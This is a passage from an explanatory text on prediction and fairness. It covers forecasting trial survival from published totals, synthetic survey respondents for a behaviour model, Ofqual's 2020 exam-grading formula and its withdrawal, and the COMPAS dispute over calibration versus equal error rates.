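| Alive without progression at 12 months | 29% (22–37%) | 22% (18–25%) |

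FRESH's forecast of median survival was good. BREAKWATER's protocol cited earlier studies suggesting about 12 months for patients with the mutation, and FRESH's forecast was closer to the actual 15.1. For the time until the cancer progressed, however, the protocol's figure of about 7 months was more accurate than FRESH's forecast of 7.7.

Fuller and colleagues compared 11 statistics. The forecast fell within the trial's 95% interval for eight, but the published value fell within the forecast's 95% range for only three. Some misses are expected, because that range leaves out the chance variation in a group of 243 patients. But from 12 months onwards, every published survival figure was above the forecast range, which suggests that the forecast underestimated long-term survival and that its range was too narrow.

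One likely reason is that treatment had improved. Of the 139 control patients who had further drug treatment after the chemotherapy, 100 received mutation-targeting drugs that did not exist at the time of the older trials. The forecast range also does not account for differences between trials that the recorded characteristics do not capture.

The published totals fixed how long patients lived on average, but not how long the minority with the mutation lived, so the forecast depended heavily on the model's own estimate of how much the mutation shortens survival. One of the older trials did not report mutation status, and the relevant arm of the other had only 16 patients with the mutation, too few to fit the model to. At first the model predicted that median survival with the mutation would be 88% of median survival without it, while in real patients it was 45%. The researchers switched to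 later versions of the model and trained them further on patients starting treatment for advanced disease, which lowered the prediction to between 56% and 59% for patients who would have qualified for the older trials. Even then, differences between the five versions accounted for 76% of the variance in the forecast of median survival.

The researchers call the forecast retrospective because BREAKWATER's results were already public when they designed the analysis. They did not feed those results into the procedure, but they knew them while making choices about the model. They present the work as a demonstration of a method and say it does not validate FRESH as a forecasting tool.

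### Building survey respondents from published averages

Transport planners also need simulated people, because traffic simulations require individual travellers with ages, jobs and cars. *SemaPop* (Qin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes how planners have reweighted survey records to match census totals, or searched for a combination of records that fits them. More recent methods train a generative model on the records, and SemaPop adds a penalty during training if the generated population's totals differ from the target.

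Psychologists have a harder version of the problem, because a published experiment often gives only averages, standard deviations and effect sizes, with no individual records. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, wanted to train a language model called Chiron to answer as a varied group of participants would. They had the published results of 63 experiments and, from an earlier project, the answers that various language models had given in the same experiments.

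The researchers first reweighted the language models' answers to match the human results as closely as possible. This was often not enough, because language models tend to give much more uniform answers than people do. If every model chooses 4 or 5 on a seven-point scale, for instance, no reweighting can produce a standard deviation above 0.5. The researchers then changed as few answers as they could to give each group the published average and spread. Finally, they ran each study's original statistical analysis on the simulated respondents and made further small changes until the differences between groups also matched.

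This produced 23,191 respondents, whose effect sizes had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones. The match is this close because the researchers edited the answers to achieve it, and it does not mean that they recovered the original participants' answers. Two sets of respondents can have the same average and standard deviation on a scale and still differ in which people gave the extreme answers, or in how their answers to different questions relate to each other.

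Ye and colleagues ran a better test by holding back 15 studies from training and having Chiron simulate 4,277 participants without giving it any of the human results. They measured effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 means that two groups' averages differ by half the typical spread within a group. Chiron's estimates were off by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.80 for the model it was built from and between 1.25 and 3.90 for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Chiron also got the direction of the effect right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 79% to 83% for the other models.

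The large errors of the other models come mostly from their uniform answers. Effect size is the difference between groups divided by the spread within them, so when simulated participants barely differ from one another, even a small difference between groups becomes a huge effect. Training on respondents with a realistic spread corrects this. An average error of 0.22 is still substantial, because it is slightly larger than the 0.2 that psychologists usually call a small effect.

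Chiron did worse than the other models on the measure that Ye and colleagues used for statistical significance. Across 53 comparisons, it correctly identified 20 significant effects, while the others identified 29 to 31. But it also correctly identified 14 cases where the human study had found no significant effect, compared with 2 to 5 for the others, so its total of 34 correct calls was about the same as theirs. A researcher who uses Chiron to screen ideas will pursue fewer false leads than with the other models, but will also discard more ideas that would have worked.

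The improvement may not come entirely from the published averages. Chiron also learned from real people's questionnaires and personal writing, and comparing it with the untrained model does not separate the effects of the different kinds of training.

### Many groups fit the same total

Fuller and colleagues call turning totals into individuals "an under-determined inverse problem", which means that many answers fit the same information. The four hospital patients' probabilities would average 0.3 whether they were 0.58, 0.34, 0.19 and 0.08, or 0.3 each, or 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, which reverses the original ranking. Choosing the smallest change to the original model's predictions gives a single answer, but only by relying on that model for everything the stated figure leaves open. If the model ranks people in the wrong order, as the electrocardiogram models did, this method won't correct it.

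A second experiment with FRESH shows how much can depend on this trust. Fuller and colleagues compared two chemotherapy regimens for advanced pancreatic cancer, which had median survivals of 11.1 and 8.5 months in separate trials. They simulated both groups and matched each to its published survival curve, then reweighted the simulated patients on the second regimen to resemble those in the first regimen's trial. This cut the gap of about 80 days by 27. The remaining 52 days might reflect a better treatment, but only if the trials did not differ in other ways that affect survival, which matching to published totals cannot establish. On the researchers' main measure, average survival time over the first year, the first regimen's advantage was 22 days, with a 95% interval from −4 to 44. Two randomised trials published in 2025 tested a modified version of the first regimen and found longer survival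 on the second. They differed from the older trials in dose and patients, so they do not settle the question either.

More stated figures can narrow the range of answers. If the hospital also knew the complication rate among its high-scoring patients, mean matching could adjust their forecasts separately from the rest. But figures for small groups, such as the 16 bowel cancer patients with the mutation, are rarer and less reliable than overall totals.

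An error in a stated total also affects everyone's prediction. If the true average for the four patients was 0.4 instead of 0.3, the first patient's probability should have been 0.71 instead of 0.58, and the last patient's 0.13 instead of 0.08. Even a correct total can make some predictions worse. *An aggregate learning approach for interpretable semi-supervised population prediction and disaggregation* (Derval, Docquier and Schaus, 2019) describes a common way to map where people live, which predicts the population of each small square of land and then rescales the predictions to match the census. If the model predicts 3,500 people for a district and the census counted 4,500, the method multiplies the prediction for every square by 4,500/3,500, or about 1.29. Suppose the missing 1,000 people all live on a new housing estate that the model overlooked. The district total is now right, but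 the prediction for the estate is still far too low, and every prediction that had been correct is 29% too high.

A close match to a total is therefore weak evidence about any one person. A model that gives all four patients a probability of 0.3 matches the average exactly but does not distinguish between them. Ye and colleagues tested individual predictions separately, by giving Chiron some of a person's answers or writing and having it predict other things about that person. Its accuracy averaged 50% over 29 kinds of data, compared with 38% to 42% for the other models. On four questionnaires that it had not been trained to predict, its accuracy fell to 39%. Only a test like this, on people whom the builder left out of the fitting and whose outcomes are known, can show whether the adjusted predictions are accurate for a particular person.

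## England's 2020 exam grades and each school's past results

In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used schools' past results to work out grades for pupils who never sat their exams. The grades covered GCSEs, taken at 16, and A levels, taken at 18 and used by universities to choose students. A hospital that adjusts its forecasts to a known complication rate can later compare them with what happened to each patient, but Ofqual had no exam results to compare its grades with.

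### Why Ofqual wanted grades to resemble earlier years

On 18 March 2020 the Education Secretary cancelled that summer's exams because of COVID-19. He later directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to that of previous years, as far as possible. Universities and employers compare applicants who left school in different years, so a jump in top grades would have made the 2020 results harder to interpret and disadvantaged the pupils of 2019 and 2021.

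Ofqual asked schools and colleges to estimate the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject, and to rank the pupils. Its report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), argues that teachers rank pupils more reliably than they grade them. In earlier studies, teachers overestimated about a third of grades, got half right and underestimated a sixth, but their estimates correlated at 0.76 to 0.85 with the actual grades. Teachers can get the grades wrong and still rank pupils correctly, for example by putting every pupil exactly one grade too high.

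Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' ranking of pupils but, except in small classes, replaced their grades. To decide how many of each grade a school would get, it used the school's results in the subject over the previous three years for A levels, or one or two years for GCSEs. It also used the earlier attainment of the school's past and present pupils (for A levels, their average GCSE results).

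### The formula

The exam boards applied this formula to each grade in each subject at each school:

P = (1 − r)C + r(C + q − p)

P is the predicted share of this year's pupils who get that grade or better. C is the share of the school's pupils who did so in the earlier years.

The terms q and p correct for a stronger or weaker intake. Ofqual divided pupils nationally into ten bands by their GCSE results and worked out how often pupils in each band got each A-level grade. In its example, 79% of the top band got an A or better, compared with 7% of the fifth band. Applying these national rates to this year's pupils gives q, and applying them to the school's earlier pupils gives p. If this year's pupils did better in their GCSEs than the earlier pupils, q is higher than p and the prediction goes up.

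Some pupils had no GCSE results on record, so the formula multiplies the correction by r, which is the share of this year's pupils with a record or the share of earlier pupils with one, whichever is lower. The formula simplifies to P = C + r(q − p), so if r is zero, the school gets its past results again.

Ofqual gives the example of a school with 35 pupils, where 42.7% of earlier pupils had a B or better. The national rates predict 43.7% for this year's pupils and 38.3% for the earlier ones, and r is 0.89. P is therefore 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4, or 47.5%. This is 16.6 of the 35 pupils, so the top 17 in the teachers' order get at least a B. Doing the same for the other grades gives an A* to the top three pupils, an A to the next five and a B to the next nine.

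Finally, the exam boards moved grade boundaries nationally to bring each subject's overall results close to a national prediction. Pupils near a boundary were the first to change grade.

### A class of 20

Suppose 60 pupils at a school took a subject over three years and three of them, or 5%, failed. This year 20 pupils are taking it, and their GCSE results are like those of their predecessors, so q equals p and the formula predicts that 95%, or 19 pupils, will pass. The pupil ranked last therefore gets a U, which is a fail.

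Whether her teacher gave her a D or even a B makes no difference as long as the other 19 pupils rank above her. The national adjustment is unlikely to raise her grade, because the procedure places her in the middle of the band of marks for a U, and the pass mark would have to fall by half a grade for her to pass. Similarly, in Ofqual's own illustration, 4 of the school's 89 earlier pupils had failed, and the lowest-ranked of the 35 pupils in 2020 gets a U.

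A school's record could also limit its top pupil's grade. Suppose nobody at the school got an A* in those three years, and this year's class differs from earlier ones only in having one pupil from the top GCSE band in place of one from the fifth. In Ofqual's illustration, 36% of top-band pupils get an A*, against 0.5% of the fifth band, so the new pupil raises the predicted share of A*s in a class of 20 by 1.8 percentage points. The share has to reach 2.5%, or half a pupil, to round up to one A*, so she gets an A at best unless the national adjustment helps her.

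### Small classes

Percentages from past results are unreliable for very small classes, so Ofqual gave the teachers' grades more weight in these. It measured size with the harmonic mean of n, the number of pupils this year, and m, the number in the earlier data:

H = 1 / (0.5/n + 0.5/m)

If H was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, Ofqual used only the formula. For values in between, Ofqual blended the two sets of predicted shares, with a weight of (15 − H)/10 on the teachers' grades. For example, a class of 8 with 24 earlier pupils has an H of 12, so the teachers' grades get a weight of 30%. The class of 20 with 60 earlier pupils has an H of 30, so the teachers' grades get no weight.

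Ofqual had considered a rule much like the actuaries' credibility weight. It would have given the formula's prediction a weight of H/(H + 6), leaving a sixth of the weight for the teachers' grades when H is 30. Ofqual rejected the rule because it wanted to determine larger classes' results by statistics alone. The pupil in last place would still have failed under this rule. If her teacher expected everyone to pass, the predicted pass rate would have risen from 95% to 95.8%, which still rounds to 19 passes out of 20.

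### The results and their withdrawal

Pupils received their A-level grades on 13 August 2020. The calculated grades were much closer to the 2019 results than the teachers' grades were.

| A-level entries | 2019 exams | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Calculated grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| A or better | 25.2% | 37.7% | 27.6% |
| B or better | 51.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| C or better | 75.5% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
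| Pass | 97.5% | 99.7% | 98.2% |

The process lowered 35.6% of the teachers' grades by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. It raised about 2% and left 58.7% unchanged. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of the final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but about 25,000 of the 718,276 grades fell by two or more. A pupil can lose a university place by dropping one grade. Teachers had given about 2,000 fails, and the calculated grades included about 13,000, still fewer than the roughly 18,000 in 2019.

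At independent schools, which charge fees, the share of entries with an A or better rose from 43.9% in 2019 to 48.6% in 2020, but at sixth-form and further education colleges it rose only from 20.5% to 20.8%. A likely reason is that independent schools tend to have smaller classes, and pupils in the smallest classes kept their teachers' generous grades.

The same thing happened across subjects. Of the schools and colleges that entered pupils for Latin, 72% had few enough to use the teachers' grades outright, and the share of pupils with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In psychology, only 8% had so few pupils, and the share with an A or better was 0.5 points above the prediction. Ofqual had expected some inflation of this kind and could have offset it by marking down pupils in larger classes, but decided that this would be unfair to them.

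Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades on 17 August, four days after the results came out, according to a notice on its *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, explain that the method "did not command public confidence". Pupils instead got the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). For most, this was the teacher's grade. GCSE results were not due until 20 August, so no GCSE pupil received a grade that the formula had lowered.

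### How accurate the method was

Nobody knows how many of the calculated grades were wrong, because there were no exam results to compare them with. Before using the method, Ofqual tested it by predicting the 2019 grades from earlier years' results. It had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked pupils by their marks in that year's exams, in effect assuming that teachers would rank their pupils perfectly.

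Even with this advantage, the method predicted the exact A-level grade for only 68% of pupils in history, 65% in biology, 61% in mathematics and 50% in French. Among schools with at least ten entrants, over 90% of its predictions were within one grade in 51 of 55 subjects. Teachers make some mistakes when ranking pupils, so the accuracy in 2020 was probably lower for classes large enough for the formula to decide the grades.

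Ofqual's report compares these figures with the reliability of ordinary marking, where the chance that an examiner's marking leads to the same grade as a senior examiner's is in a similar range. However, the marking figures come from real examiners, while the method's figures depend on a perfect ranking. An examiner's mistake also concerns work the pupil actually did, which someone else can mark again.

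A variant of the method put less weight on a school's past results when they came from only a few pupils. It was more accurate than the simpler version in all eight subjects in which Ofqual compared them, by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points. Ofqual chose the simpler version partly because its errors were less closely related to a school's mix of pupils, such as the share of girls or of pupils with special educational needs.

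### Why teachers' grades alone were also unfair

Ofqual had good reasons for not simply using the teachers' grades. Stratton and colleagues found that these were on average about half a grade higher than in earlier years, for both GCSEs and A levels. Ofqual interviewed more than 50 school staff, and nearly all said they had graded pupils on what they should be able to achieve, without allowing for those who underperform on exam day.

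Schools also used different procedures. Some gave teachers the school's past results as a guide, while others asked for grades first and then adjusted those that looked too high. A pupil could therefore lose a university place to an equally able pupil whose school graded more generously. Ofqual could not test a method that relied more on teachers' grades, because it had no comparable ones from earlier years.

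Stratton and colleagues found that the relationships between grades and pupils' characteristics had changed little since 2018 and 2019, which suggests that the generous grading did not strongly favour particular groups. But some schools could still have graded more generously than others with similar pupils, and the researchers could not compare pupils' grades with those they would have got in exams.

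Some of the excess would have appeared even if teachers had not been optimistic. Suppose ten pupils each have a 60% chance of a B and a 40% chance of a C. Each pupil's most likely grade is a B, so a teacher who follows Ofqual's instructions gives ten Bs, although on average only six of the pupils would get one. The researchers who guessed voters' race from their names had a similar problem when they treated each person's most likely category as the true one.

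Correcting the total can make the individual grades less accurate. The teacher's ten Bs would be right for six pupils on average. If an exam board picks four of the ten at random and lowers them to a C, the total looks right, but the expected number of correct grades falls to 5.2. Lowering grades by rank order improves accuracy only if the ranking predicts well enough which pupils would have got a C. An implausibly high total is good evidence that some pupils would have done worse in an exam, but it doesn't show which ones.

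### An expected total and a quota

If 5% of a school's past pupils failed, a class of 20 can be expected to have one fail on average, but the actual number varies. If this year's pupils resemble a random sample from the same population as the past pupils, the chance that nobody fails is 0.95^20, or 36%. The chance of exactly one fail is 38%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. Ofqual's method turned the average into a quota of one. Even with a perfect ranking, it would wrongly fail the lowest-ranked pupil in 36% of such classes and wrongly pass at least one pupil in 26%.

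The teacher's grades might have helped to show which kind of class this was. If the weakest pupil had been getting Ds all year, this was probably a class in which everyone would pass. But the method used only her rank, which is the same whether she is just behind the others or far behind. The exam board could use the ranking to identify the pupil most likely to fail, but not to work out whether anyone would fail.

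For a whole country, the difference between an expected total and a quota hardly matters. About 87,000 pupils took A-level mathematics in 2020. If the true failure rate were 5%, chance would typically move the national share of fails by less than 0.1 percentage points, compared with about 5 points in a class of 20. Ofqual therefore had a much better case for keeping national results stable than for fixing each school's results. Its own test showed that schools' results vary more than the method allowed. In GCSE English, schools' results changed more between 2018 and 2019 than the method predicted.

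In a normal year, Ofqual also uses statistical predictions to check national results, but it allows some deviation, and senior examiners look at pupils' work before setting the grade boundaries. Each pupil's marks then determine her grade, so a school can do better than its record. In 2020 there were no marks, so Ofqual had to use predictions both to check national results and to determine each pupil's grade.

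The 5% was a forecast for the class of 2020 based on the school's earlier classes, whereas the total used in mean matching was known. Correcting for GCSE results improved the forecast but could not account for a new teacher or an unusually hard-working class. Ofqual decided not to project schools' trends forward because few schools improve steadily. Only 0.8% had GCSE results that rose by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016. That is a good reason not to assume that a school will improve, but it meant that pupils at schools that had improved were still judged by the results of earlier, weaker classes.

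Ofqual's report found no evidence that the process introduced bias against any demographic or socio-economic group. Ofqual checked this by comparing the gaps between groups with those in earlier years. A method based on past results could pass that test and still give a strong pupil at a weak school too low a grade. Even if the school's grades were right overall, she could object that she should be treated as an individual.

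A softer rule would have let each school's results differ from its record by the usual year-to-year variation, and required evidence only for teachers' grades outside that range. The teacher in the example could then have passed all 20 pupils. But if most schools had used the leeway to give higher grades, national results would still have risen, and pupils at cautious schools would have lost out. To prevent this, Ofqual would have needed evidence of how generous each school was, such as results from a common test or a comparison of its teachers' past predictions with the actual results.

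## COMPAS and the conflict between calibration and equal error rates

Ofqual deliberately built each school's past results into its pupils' grades. A model's predictions can also reflect a group's record without anyone adding it, because the training data already contain it. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In one Florida county, Black defendants were rearrested more often than white defendants and had higher COMPAS scores on average. The dispute was about whether a fair score should reflect the difference in rearrest rates.

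### ProPublica's analysis of Broward County

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe (later equivant), labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

In 2016 ProPublica examined the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, where courts used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to court records and checked whether each defendant was arrested again within two years, the period used in Northpointe's own guide. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a hearing. They treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, and "flagged" below refers to defendants with such a score.

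The follow-up covered 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| Measure | Definition | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all defendants who had a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Precision | Share of flagged defendants who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | Share of defendants with no new arrest who had a flag | 45% | 23% |
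| False negative rate | Share of defendants with a new arrest who had no flag | 28% | 48% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely not to have been flagged. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

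ProPublica found an even larger ratio between the false positive rates when it counted only scores of 8 or more, so the lower cut-off that some critics objected to does not explain the gap. Differences in criminal history do not fully explain it either. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The odds were still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

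The exact percentages deserve some caution because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important problem in the files that ProPublica built for the two-year follow-up. Outsiders also cannot inspect the formula, which Northpointe kept secret. ProPublica reported that the scores came from 137 questions, but equivant objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) that most of those items measure what help a defendant needs and play no part in the risk score.

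### The maker's reply

Northpointe answered that a flag meant nearly the same thing for both groups. As the table shows, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest. If anything, a flag slightly understated the risk for Black defendants, so a judge who knew only the flag and the defendant's race would have had no reason to discount the flag because the defendant was Black.

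Other defenders of the tool made the same point about the full range of scores. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, a share r of the people given a score of r have the outcome. For example, if a score is calibrated, 60% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants with a score of 0.6 are arrested again. COMPAS scores are ranks, so a 6 does not mean 60%. Researchers therefore test the weaker condition that defendants with the same score have the same rate of new arrests in both groups. Chouldechova found that COMPAS approximately met this condition.

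ProPublica's complaint corresponds to a different criterion, equalized odds, which requires a tool to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in every group. COMPAS failed this test. The two sides were dividing the same counts by different totals. Precision is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest, while the false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest who were flagged.

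### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe could not have fixed the error rates while keeping precision equal. Her argument needs only some counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who will have a new arrest is pN, and the tool correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate:

true positives = pN × (1 − FNR)

Precision, or PPV (positive predictive value), is the share of flags that are correct. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones:

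false positives = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who will have no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate, every term on the right side of the equation is equal except p/(1 − p), the base rate expressed as odds. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate.

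Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people, with a base rate of 50% in group A and 25% in group B. In both groups, its precision is 0.6 and its false negative rate is 0.4. In group A, 500 people will have a new arrest, and the tool flags 300 of them. Since its precision is 0.6, it must flag 500 people in total, including 200 of the 500 who will not have a new arrest. Its false positive rate is therefore 40%. In group B, the tool flags 150 of the 250 people who will have a new arrest and 100 of the 750 who will not, so its false positive rate is 13%. The false positive rates differ even though the tool flags the same share of people who will have a new arrest in both groups and its flags are equally reliable.

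For the two groups' false positive rates to match, either their false negative rates or their precision must differ. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 13% while keeping its precision at 0.6 would raise its false negative rate from 40% to 80%. Chouldechova calculated that a similar change in Broward County would have meant missing around 70% of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest. If group B instead had the same error rates as group A, 40% each, the tool would flag 150 people in group B with a new arrest and 300 without, so only a third of those flags would be correct. Chouldechova thinks unequal precision may be the better choice in some cases, partly because small differences in precision allow a wide range of error rates.

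She was concerned with what courts do with a flag. If a flag added ten days of detention, Black defendants in Broward County would have spent about two more days in custody on average than white defendants, both among those who had a new arrest and among those who did not. In her more realistic version, which used Pennsylvania's sentencing ranges, Black defendants would have received longer average sentences at every level of charge except the most serious, where there were too few cases to tell.

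### The impossibility theorem

Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who will have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

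They proved that no method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The conflict follows from a little algebra. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people who will have the outcome and y the average score of those who will not, and suppose that each is the same in both groups. A group's overall average is px + (1 − p)y. Setting this equal to p and rearranging gives 1 − x = y × (1 − p)/p. For group A, with a base rate of 50%, this means 1 − x = y. For group B, at 25%, it means 1 − x = 3y. Both equations hold only if y is 0 and x is 1, so everyone who will have the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

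If the base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, though it may still fail them. For example, giving every person the base rate meets all three but is no use for deciding whom to release. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The result applies to scores from any source, including a judge's own estimates.

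If a tool is calibrated, its average scores must therefore differ between groups whenever their base rates do. For example, if 50% of one group and 25% of another will have a new arrest, their average scores must differ by 25 percentage points. This property is called base rate tracking. The scores can differ in this way even if the tool never receives a person's race. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues attributed part of the COMPAS gap to prior arrests, which were more common among Black defendants and help to predict new arrests.

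### What equal error rates require

Equalized odds treats a difference in base rates in almost the opposite way. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of the people who will have a new arrest have a recent conviction, compared with 15% of those who will not. A recent conviction then has a likelihood ratio of 4. By Bayes' rule, someone with a recent conviction has an 80% chance of a new arrest in group A, where the base rate is 50%, but only a 57% chance in group B, where it is 25%. A calibrated score that took account of group would give these two probabilities.

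If a court detained everyone above 70%, it would detain people with a recent conviction in group A but not in group B. Lowering the cut-off for group B to 50% would equalise the error rates, at 15% for false positives and 40% for false negatives. The court would then be acting on the conviction alone and ignoring the group's base rate. But it would detain people in group B with a 57% chance of a new arrest, while someone in group A with the same chance might go free. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes this as a conflict between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals.

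*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced a general procedure for adjusting a finished model, which includes setting separate cut-offs for each group. For each group, the analyst plots the share of true cases caught at every possible cut-off against the false positive rate. Equalized odds requires a point on the plot that both groups can reach. If the score separates people equally well in both groups, their curves coincide and one cut-off per group is enough. If one curve lies below the other, there may be no useful pair of cut-offs that works, and some decisions then have to be random. In that case, the analyst picks two cut-offs for a group, always flags people above the upper one, never flags people below the lower one, and uses a weighted coin toss for those in between.

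The randomness makes predictions worse in the group where they were better. In the earlier example, the tool made 400 errors per 1,000 people in group A and 200 in group B. If a court had only the flags and wanted group B to have group A's error rates, it would have to randomly remove 23% of group B's flags and randomly flag 34% of the group's unflagged members. Errors in group B would double to 400 per 1,000, and nobody in group A would be better off. A court with the full scores could usually equalize the rates while adding fewer errors, but Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that equalized odds always holds every group to the accuracy of the one that is hardest to predict.

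They used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to measure the cost to a hypothetical lender that profits when more than 82% of its borrowers avoid default. Using one cut-off for all races gave 99.3% of the maximum profit, while equalized odds gave 80.2%. Equal opportunity, a weaker rule that only requires equal approval rates among people who would not default, gave 92.8%. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) found that building equalized odds into a model's training always does at least as well as adjusting the model afterwards, and generally does better.

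Hardt and colleagues see some merit in the cost because it gives the lender a reason to collect better data on the groups it predicts badly. That incentive is weaker in a criminal court because, while a lender loses money on its own mistakes, a court's mistakes mostly harm defendants detained unnecessarily and victims of crimes that detention would have prevented.

Error rates also do not show what causes a gap between groups. Hardt and colleagues compare two lenders. One adjusts an applicant's score by race because race correlates with default. The other uses only the applicant's wealth, which affects repayment directly but differs between races. Most people would call the first practice profiling and might accept the second. Yet the researchers constructed a case in which scores, races and outcomes follow the same pattern for both lenders, so no test based on these three could distinguish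 the lenders. An auditor would have to find out what the inputs mean and how they affect the outcome.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

All the figures so far count new arrests, but courts want to know about new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many defendants with no new arrest in the Broward data may therefore have reoffended without getting caught. This would distort a comparison between groups if police catch offenders in some groups more often than in others.

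Suppose 400 out of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods. Police catch 60% of the reoffenders in the heavily patrolled one and 40% in the other, so the arrest rates are 24% and 16%. A model trained on arrests will treat residents of the heavily patrolled neighbourhood as 1.5 times as risky, although they are no more likely to reoffend. It will also pass a calibration test, because the test uses the same arrests. If prior arrests are among the inputs, these residents will also have longer records for the same conduct. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) makes this point about COMPAS-like tools, since racial profiling influences who has prior arrests.

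Equalising the error rates does not solve the problem, because those rates also depend on arrests. Imagine a perfect tool that flags exactly the 400 reoffenders in each neighbourhood. In the patrolled one, 160 of them escape arrest and are counted as false positives, which gives a false positive rate of 21%. In the other, 240 escape, and the rate is 29%. An auditor would conclude that the tool was biased against the less patrolled neighbourhood, but adjusting it to equalise the rates would make a perfect tool worse. If reoffending were measured by actual crimes, the base rate would be 40% in both neighbourhoods and the impossibility theorem would not apply.

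Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that a fairness constraint may lower accuracy at predicting arrests without lowering accuracy at predicting crimes, so researchers who measure its effect using arrests can overstate the danger to the public. They also dispute that the base rates differ, since reliable figures exist only for arrests, not for who commits crimes. The first argument is sound. The second leaves the question open, because a lack of reliable figures does not show that the true rates are equal, and arrest data are more misleading for some offences than for others.

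*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) reviews research finding that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where police choose whom to stop. For violent crime, Fogliato and colleagues examined almost 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Within each state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for assault and robbery.

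The main reason was that arrest rates were lower in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into minor violence against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Their data exclude unreported crimes, but they don't support the idea that arrests for violence generally exaggerate Black offending. COMPAS's general score is more exposed to the problem because it predicts an arrest for any felony or misdemeanour.

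With reliable detection rates, a builder could correct the base rates. Dividing 24% by 0.6 and 16% by 0.4 gives the true rate of 40% in both neighbourhoods. This would be a good use of a stated statistic, for much the same reason as using cancer prevalence to make up for missing tests. But Fogliato and colleagues found that arrest rates varied greatly by place and type of offence, and they explain that a builder cannot work out the correction from police records alone. Applying a single national ratio could easily make a particular county's estimates worse.

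### When the measured gap is partly real

Better data might shrink the gap without closing it. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) accepts that biased data account for a significant part of the differences in predicted risk, but argues that another significant part is probably real, because an unjust society gives some groups worse schools, fewer jobs and poorer neighbourhoods, which affect what people go on to do. If he is right, the moral question is whether a court may act on a prediction that is accurate only because of earlier injustice.

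The philosopher Deborah Hellman, whose account Eidelson sets out, thinks there is a strong reason not to compound injustice. A decision compounds an injustice when it adds to the harm of an earlier wrong and the decision-maker takes that wrong or its effects as a reason for acting. In her example, a state grants early release to prisoners with a low risk of reoffending, and having suffered abuse as a child predicts reoffending. If the state keeps a man in prison because he was abused, he suffers a second time for what someone else did to him. A shop that opens near a rival weakened by a robbery does not compound the injustice of the robbery if it would have opened there anyway.

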